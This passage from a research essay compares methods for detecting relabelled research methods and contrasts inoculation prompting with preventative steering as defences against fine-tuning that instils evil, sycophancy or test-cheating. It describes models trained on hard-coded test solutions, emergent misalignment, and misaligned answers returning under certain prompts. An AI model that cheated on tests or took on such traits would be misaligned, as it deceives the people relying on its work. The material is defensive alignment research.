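*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that embeddings mix a paper's contribution with its topic and style. Suppose a paper's vector has a topic part of length 3 and, at right angles to it, a method part of length 1. Two papers with the same topic and unrelated methods then have a cosine of 9/10, while two with the same method and unrelated topics have a cosine of 1/10. A search for similar papers would rank the first pair far above the second, although only the second pair shares a method.

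In *Same Problem, Different Field*, Kulikowski (2026) tries to remove the topic from papers before comparing them. A language model describes what each paper computes without using the field's vocabulary or the names of known methods. PageRank, for example, becomes "the stationary distribution of a damped random walk on a weighted graph".

Kulikowski tested this on 109 papers from 18 families of methods. The task was to find papers from different fields that solve the same problem. Average precision, which is 1 when every true match ranks above every false one, rose from 0.222 with the papers' abstracts to 0.513 with the rewritten descriptions. Four embedding models trained on scientific papers did worse on the abstracts than a simple comparison of word counts, because they had learned to recognise shared topics and citations, which usually differ between fields.

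In a larger collection of 501 papers, three language models judged the top-ranked pairs, excluding those Kulikowski had planted. They rated 8 of the top 30 as genuine candidates, and none of 30 random pairs. The method therefore makes a search much shorter, but closer checking still rules out most of its suggestions. Kulikowski ran software to verify four of the matches. In one case, an open program for a general statistical problem reproduced the output of a specialised program for antibiotic dosing.

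### Reused methods in machine-written research

Language models make it easy to relabel a method by accident. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that models restate ideas from their training data without attribution, and that users cannot reliably tell a synthesis of many sources from a paraphrase of one.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to examine 50 machine-written research documents, assume that the ideas were copied, and look for the sources. In 12 documents (24%), the method either matched one or two earlier papers step by step or combined large parts of two or three without credit. The source papers' authors confirmed these cases. The share rises to 36% if it includes cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the source authors. The instructions may have made the experts too suspicious, and source authors lowered four of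 the experts' scores by at least two points on a five-point scale.

One of the copied proposals used the term "resonance graph" for what an earlier paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix", and the rest of its method matched that paper part by part. Expert reviewers in a previous study had missed the match. They were rating novelty and feasibility and had not been asked to look for a source.

Gupta and Pruthi then tested automatic detectors on 480 published papers that GPT-4o had disguised as new proposals. They tested two of the detectors, OpenScholar and Turnitin, on only 36 of the proposals.

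| Detector | Copies caught |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, given the source paper | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the source paper | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o, searching for the source | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching for the source | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 32.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from memory | 1.3% |
| OpenScholar (academic search system) | 0% |
| Turnitin (commercial plagiarism detector) | 0% |

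Every proposal in the test was a copy, so a detector that flagged every proposal would have scored 100%. The table still shows that finding the source paper is harder than recognising the match once given the paper. If the two models are as accurate at judging papers they find as papers they are given, their searches found the right paper about 77% and 58% of the time.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, measured false alarms as well. They disguised each of 95 papers in four ways, from a change of voice to a rewrite that starts from a different theory. Their system, ClaimNov, splits a proposal into claims about its problem, method, resources and results, then looks for earlier claims that cover them. A language model gives a verdict based on the matches. ClaimNov caught 367 of the 380 disguised papers (97%). It wrongly rejected 1.5% of 400 machine-generated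 ideas that were new at the time and later published by researchers, at least in part.

But ClaimNov had to find each source among at most 20 papers, so this test is closer to Gupta and Pruthi's condition where the detector is given the source than to a search of the whole literature. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when copies are rare. At the rates in this test, about 96% of ClaimNov's rejections would be correct if one proposal in four were a disguised copy, but only about 39% would be if one in 100 were.

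ClaimNov also computes a novelty score, which gives the problem a weight of 0.4, results 0.3, the method 0.2 and resources 0.1. Suppose a proposal makes one claim each about its problem, method and results, and earlier work fully covers the method but nothing else. Its novelty score is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or 0.78 out of 1. This is a sensible score for a research proposal, because applying a known method to a new problem can be valuable. Someone looking for relabelled alignment methods would want to give the method most of the weight. (The score doesn't decide ClaimNov's verdict by itself, since the judging model sees all the matches.)

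Comparing one claim at a time helps when two proposals overlap only in part. Liu and colleagues added one existing contribution to each of 100 new proposals. ClaimNov accepted 91 of them, while the best existing check accepted 76. *OpenNovelty* (2026) also compares papers contribution by contribution, and its developers have published reports on more than 500 conference submissions.

Another kind of detector looks for signs of copying. In *Beyond Representational Similarity*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) measure how much better a language model predicts a text when given the suspected source. On a plagiarism benchmark, 92% of the text pairs they flagged were real cases of reuse, and they caught 97% of all such cases. They flagged only 0.125% of pairs of news articles about the same event.

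Separate reports of one event are a bit like two groups reaching the same method independently, since the content matches but neither copied the other. A detector that ignores such pairs is useful for finding relabelled methods, but it would probably miss this kind of convergence.

### What the authors of the three cases acknowledged

In the debate paper, Irving and colleagues are unusually open about where their method came from. They write that they found debate "while trying to better understand amplification", and they devote a section to how the two are related. They divide amplification into three parts: an answerer, a questioner that produces subquestions, and a checker that combines the answers. The answerer corresponds to a debater and the checker to the judge. The questioner has no exact counterpart, because it learns from subquestions that humans write, while the second debater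 learns by competing with the first.

They also compare what the methods assume about people. Debate assumes that lying is harder than arguing against a lie, and amplification assumes that lying is harder than questioning one. They suggest training the questioner adversarially and training the debaters partly on statements that humans provide, which would bring the methods closer together.

The reference list gives the amplification paper as "in review". Sorting the two methods by publication date could therefore put debate before amplification, which inspired it. The text correctly describes that influence, but only later proofs showed that the two methods differ in the range of problems they can solve.

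In the other two cases, what authors wrote about related work was a poor guide to how closely the methods match. Zou and colleagues emphasised how representation engineering differs from activation engineering, yet part of their method is identical to it. Miao and colleagues claimed an equivalence with pessimism that does not strictly apply to the system they trained. Neither statement is dishonest, but authors describe whole research programmes or simplified versions of their methods, and a reader comparing two particular procedures needs more detail.

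A missing citation is even harder to interpret than an explicit statement. When two papers appear close together, a missing citation may only mean that neither group had seen the other's work. The papers on activation engineering, representation engineering and LEACE, for example, all date from 2023. Singh and colleagues made the link between steering and erasure explicit in 2024.

Names, dates and citations can suggest that someone relabelled a method, and they can record which earlier work the authors say they drew on. They cannot show that two procedures are the same, because papers can use the same words for different steps and can also describe the same steps differently.

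Two different methods can both be called "steering." Gaintseva and colleagues' equivalence between "standard steering" and LEACE does not cover adding a fixed vector, as Turner and colleagues do. A reader who matches terms might wrongly apply the equivalence to Turner and colleagues' method.

The pessimistic formula for reward-model ensembles is called the entropic risk measure in finance. A search by topic would probably give a false negative here, because papers on the ensemble formula discuss language models, answers and human preferences, while papers on the risk measure discuss investments and losses. A description in Kulikowski's style, such as "minus β times the logarithm of the average of exp(−r/β)", would fit both.

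## Inoculation prompting and preventative steering, a recent pair tested against the criteria

Fine-tuning data can teach a model something useful and something unwanted at the same time. For example, solutions that cheat on coding tests teach both programming and cheating. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering, two methods from 2025, push the model towards the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, the first with text and the second with a vector. Both methods remove the push before anyone uses the model.

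### The two procedures

In inoculation prompting, a developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, leaves the answers unchanged, and fine-tunes as usual. Afterwards, people use the model without the instruction.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave about 60% of its answers in Spanish and 40% in French. When they added the instruction to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

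In a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2-7B on coding solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. Although every training example was hard-coded this way, two of the four inoculation instructions produced a model that solved more problems correctly than before training. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write C#, worked much less well.

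Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, follow their procedure:

1. Ask the model the same questions under a system prompt that demands the trait and under a neutral one. Keep the pairs of answers that another model judges to differ in the trait.
2. Average the hidden states over each set of answers. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector v.
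3. During fine-tuning, add εv to the hidden states at one layer, at every token, where ε sets the strength.
4. Remove the vector after training.

A persona vector is therefore a difference of means, and the third step is ordinary activation steering applied during training. In their main experiment, Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious answers. A judging model then scored the fine-tuned model's new answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. The average score was 91.6 without a defence and 32.8 with preventative steering at ε = 2.

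### How two teams came to share a name

The two October 2025 papers describe each other as concurrent work. Wichers and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that Daniel Tan suggested the name after they discovered that both teams were testing the same idea. Tan and colleagues thank Samuel Marks, an author of the other paper, for feedback. The teams seem to have reached the idea separately, which makes this a case of convergence, but they were in contact before they published. Because they agreed on a name, readers did not mistake one method for two.

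Both teams also had predecessors. Tan and Niels Warncke had co-written an earlier paper on emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious more broadly. That paper found less misalignment when the training prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Tan and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues for "preventative prompting", so part of the idea seems to have already been published.

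Anthropic writes on its Alignment Science Blog that preventative steering can be viewed as a variant of inoculation prompting. This reasonably describes the idea behind preventative steering, but it doesn't establish how closely the two methods match.

### The shared explanation

The usual explanation is that training puts less pressure on the weights to encode a trait if something else already supplies it. Wichers et al. and Tan et al. give this explanation for prompts, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it for steering vectors.

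Suppose the next word in an answer is either rude or polite, and is rude in 90% of the training data. If the model gives the rude word probability p, training changes that word's logit in proportion to

0.9 − p.

At p = 0.1, the push is 0.8. If a prompt or vector raises p to 0.85, the push falls to 0.05 and the weights barely change. If it raises p to 0.99, the push becomes −0.09, so training makes the model itself less rude. The loss is lowest at p = 0.9, where the push changes sign.

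Wichers and colleagues found some support for this explanation. In four settings, instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to prevent it better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But on the coding task with Qwen-2-7B, none of the instructions produced any cheating before training, and some still worked. The model may have learned to follow them during training.

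### Operation and optimum

The two methods are different operations. Preventative steering leaves every layer before the chosen one unchanged, whereas an inoculation prompt can affect all of them through attention. Neither is a special case of the other, because a persona vector has the same effect on the hidden states at every token, while a prompt's effect varies from token to token.

The two methods have the same optimum if the loss covers only the answers. With the instruction or vector in place, each objective is highest when the model gives each answer as often as it occurs in the training data. But ordinary fine-tuning has that optimum too, and the optimum doesn't determine how the model behaves once the instruction or vector is removed, which is the behavior that matters. For example, a model that always speaks Spanish and one that speaks it only when told to can fit the inoculated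 data equally well.

In a simplified case of preventative steering, training can freely adjust the bias b of the steered layer, and ordinary fine-tuning would end at b*. Adding the steering vector εv makes the total bias b + εv, so training reaches the same optimum at b = b* − εv. Removing the vector after training leaves the bias at b* − εv, which gives the ordinary fine-tuned model steered away from the trait. The final model then depends on ε but not on how much of the trait the model had before training.

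Grant and colleagues' results fit this prediction, although they trained LoRAs rather than biases. They applied preventative steering to the original model and to one that already scored 91.7 for evil. At every steering strength they tried on both models, the reductions compared with undefended training differed by no more than 2.8 points.

### Behaviour

To compare the methods fairly, Grant and colleagues adjusted the strength of inoculation prompting by drawing a prompt at random for each training example and varying the number of prompts in the set. Larger sets gave a weaker defence, with evil scores of 1.7 for one prompt, 31.6 for three and 75.7 for ten. They then rewrote the training answers in capitals and looked for settings at which both methods let the model learn this harmless habit about equally.

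The table shows trait scores at the chosen settings. The brackets give the percentage of capital letters the model used after separate training runs on the capitalised data.

| Trait and model | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evil, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | 32.8 (58%) | 31.6 (50%) |
| Evil, Qwen2.5-14B | 92.6 | 62.5 (94%) | 64.1 (87%) |
| Evil, Qwen3-4B | 90.4 | 42.2 (98%) | 2.2 (75%) |
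| Evil, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 55.8 (97%) | 0.9 (83%) |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.2 | 37.1 (36%) | 17.8 (30%) |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3 | 86.0 (65%) | 60.7 (40%) |

The first row is nearly a tie, but the approximate 90% interval for the difference runs from −4 to +7 points, too wide to pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. In the other rows, inoculation prompting does about as well or much better. Part of its advantage may come from imperfect matching, since it also blocked more of the capitals in every row. But even at ε = 9, steering left evil scores of 12.7 on Qwen3-4B and 23.1 on Llama, so imperfect matching probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

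The ranking reverses when the model already has the trait. Grant and colleagues took the model that scored 91.7 and trained it again on the same malicious data. Compared with undefended retraining, steering at ε = 2 left the score 61 points lower, while inoculation with three prompts left it 0.7 points lower. In a milder case, where the model started at 34.3, single prompts brought the score down to 25.5 on average and steering to 2.1.

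The rude-word example suggests why. Once the model has the trait, it already predicts the data well, so a prompt can do little to improve its predictions. A strong enough vector still raises p above 0.9, so training pushes p back down.

These results show that the two methods don't behave the same in general, even though their averages nearly tie in some settings. Another apparent tie comes from a forum post, *preventative steering has advantages over inoculation 2*. According to a commenter, it claims that both methods completely removed emergent misalignment, but the rate without either was only 1.4%, so any difference between them would be hard to detect.

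The rough counterpart here to reach, defined earlier for methods of supervision, is the range of traits each method can keep out. On Qwen3-4B, steering lowered the hallucination score only from 99.2 to 98.5, while inoculation lowered it to 56.3. But *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports three cases in which a prompt could not bring out the trait: a cipher the model had never learned, hate speech that a safety-trained model refused to write, and sycophancy in a model not trained to follow instructions. In these cases, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, while preventative steering worked in two of the three.

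Steering can also depend on what a prompt brings out, because the standard procedure computes the vector from the model's own answers to prompts. Qwen3-4B refused to give evil answers, so the procedure produced a vector that separated refusals from normal answers, and training with it gave no protection. Grant and colleagues had to compute the vector from evil answers written by another model.

These failures show that the two methods do not always fail on the same data. A finer test would be to train one model with each method on the same datasets and compare which individual questions still bring out the trait.

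### Mechanism

Grant and colleagues measured how the two defences change the training signal in Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning. They computed the cosine between the evil vector and the direction in which training would move each hidden state, then averaged it over 200 examples.

| Condition | Average loss per token | Cosine with the evil vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 3.70 | +0.0122 |
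| Inoculation prompting | 3.36 | +0.0023 |
| Preventative steering, ε = 2 | 3.97 | −0.0214 |

Inoculation makes the data less surprising and nearly removes the push towards evil, as the shared explanation predicts. Steering at this strength makes the data more surprising and reverses the push. Steering lowers the loss only up to about ε = 1, but it keeps improving as a defence well beyond that. Going beyond that point corresponds to raising p past 0.9 in the rude-word example.

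The two methods may therefore share a mechanism at low strength and differ mainly because a developer can strengthen a vector more than a prompt. One result supporting this is that the loss is lowest at ε = 0.75 without a prompt and at ε = 0.25 with the inoculation prompts, so the prompts seem to do part of what the vector does.

Other results suggest that the prompts also do something else. When Grant and colleagues removed the part of the training signal along the evil vector, this weakened steering's defence, and the evil score rose from 23.6 to 43.2. Under inoculation the score barely changed, going from 1.2 to 1.1. This comes close to meeting the test for a different mechanism, in which removing a component disables one method and leaves the other intact. But steering still worked in part, and inoculation was much the stronger defence in this comparison, so it may have lost some strength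 without the score showing it.

Grant and colleagues also tried adding vectors estimated from the prompts' average effect on hidden states at every layer, but the vectors did not reproduce the prompts' effect on the training signal.

Grant and colleagues claimed in an earlier abstract that the methods work "through distinct mechanisms". In the later version, they say more cautiously that the methods are not interchangeable but that neither has been fully explained, which fits the evidence better.

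A more direct test would be to measure how far the inoculation prompt moves hidden states along v, then subtract that movement during fine-tuning while leaving the prompt in place. If inoculation still worked, it would not need the direction that steering uses. If it failed, but still worked when an equally large movement along other directions was subtracted instead, the two methods would depend on the same direction. Comparing circuits in the fine-tuned models could then show whether the two methods also suppress the trait through the same components.

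A rival explanation is that the model learns to show the trait only when the training prompt is present. The forum post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can have this effect. In Grant and colleagues' tests, random and neutral prompts left at least 95% of the evil score, and a random vector left 98%, so an arbitrary cue was not enough there. Both defences still depend partly on context, because changing the system prompt at evaluation cut the remaining score from about 33 to 4.8 after steering and from 31.6 to 1.2 after inoculation, while the undefended model's score fell by only 6.7 points.

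With inoculation prompting, some contexts bring the trait back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1, inoculated while learning to write insecure code, still gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts. Riché and colleagues found that prompts that negate the inoculation prompt or share its keywords can have the same effect. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that, in Qwen2.5 models, prompts that revived a trait more strongly also produced hidden states closer to those from the inoculated training context. Hidden-state similarity predicted the trait's return better than similarity in wording did, but the evidence is correlational.

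Running the same prompts on preventatively steered models would show whether they share this weakness. Steering gives the model no sentence to associate with the trait, so related wording might have less effect. The steering vector would be the closest equivalent of the inoculation prompt, so researchers could add it back at several strengths to see how much of the trait returns.
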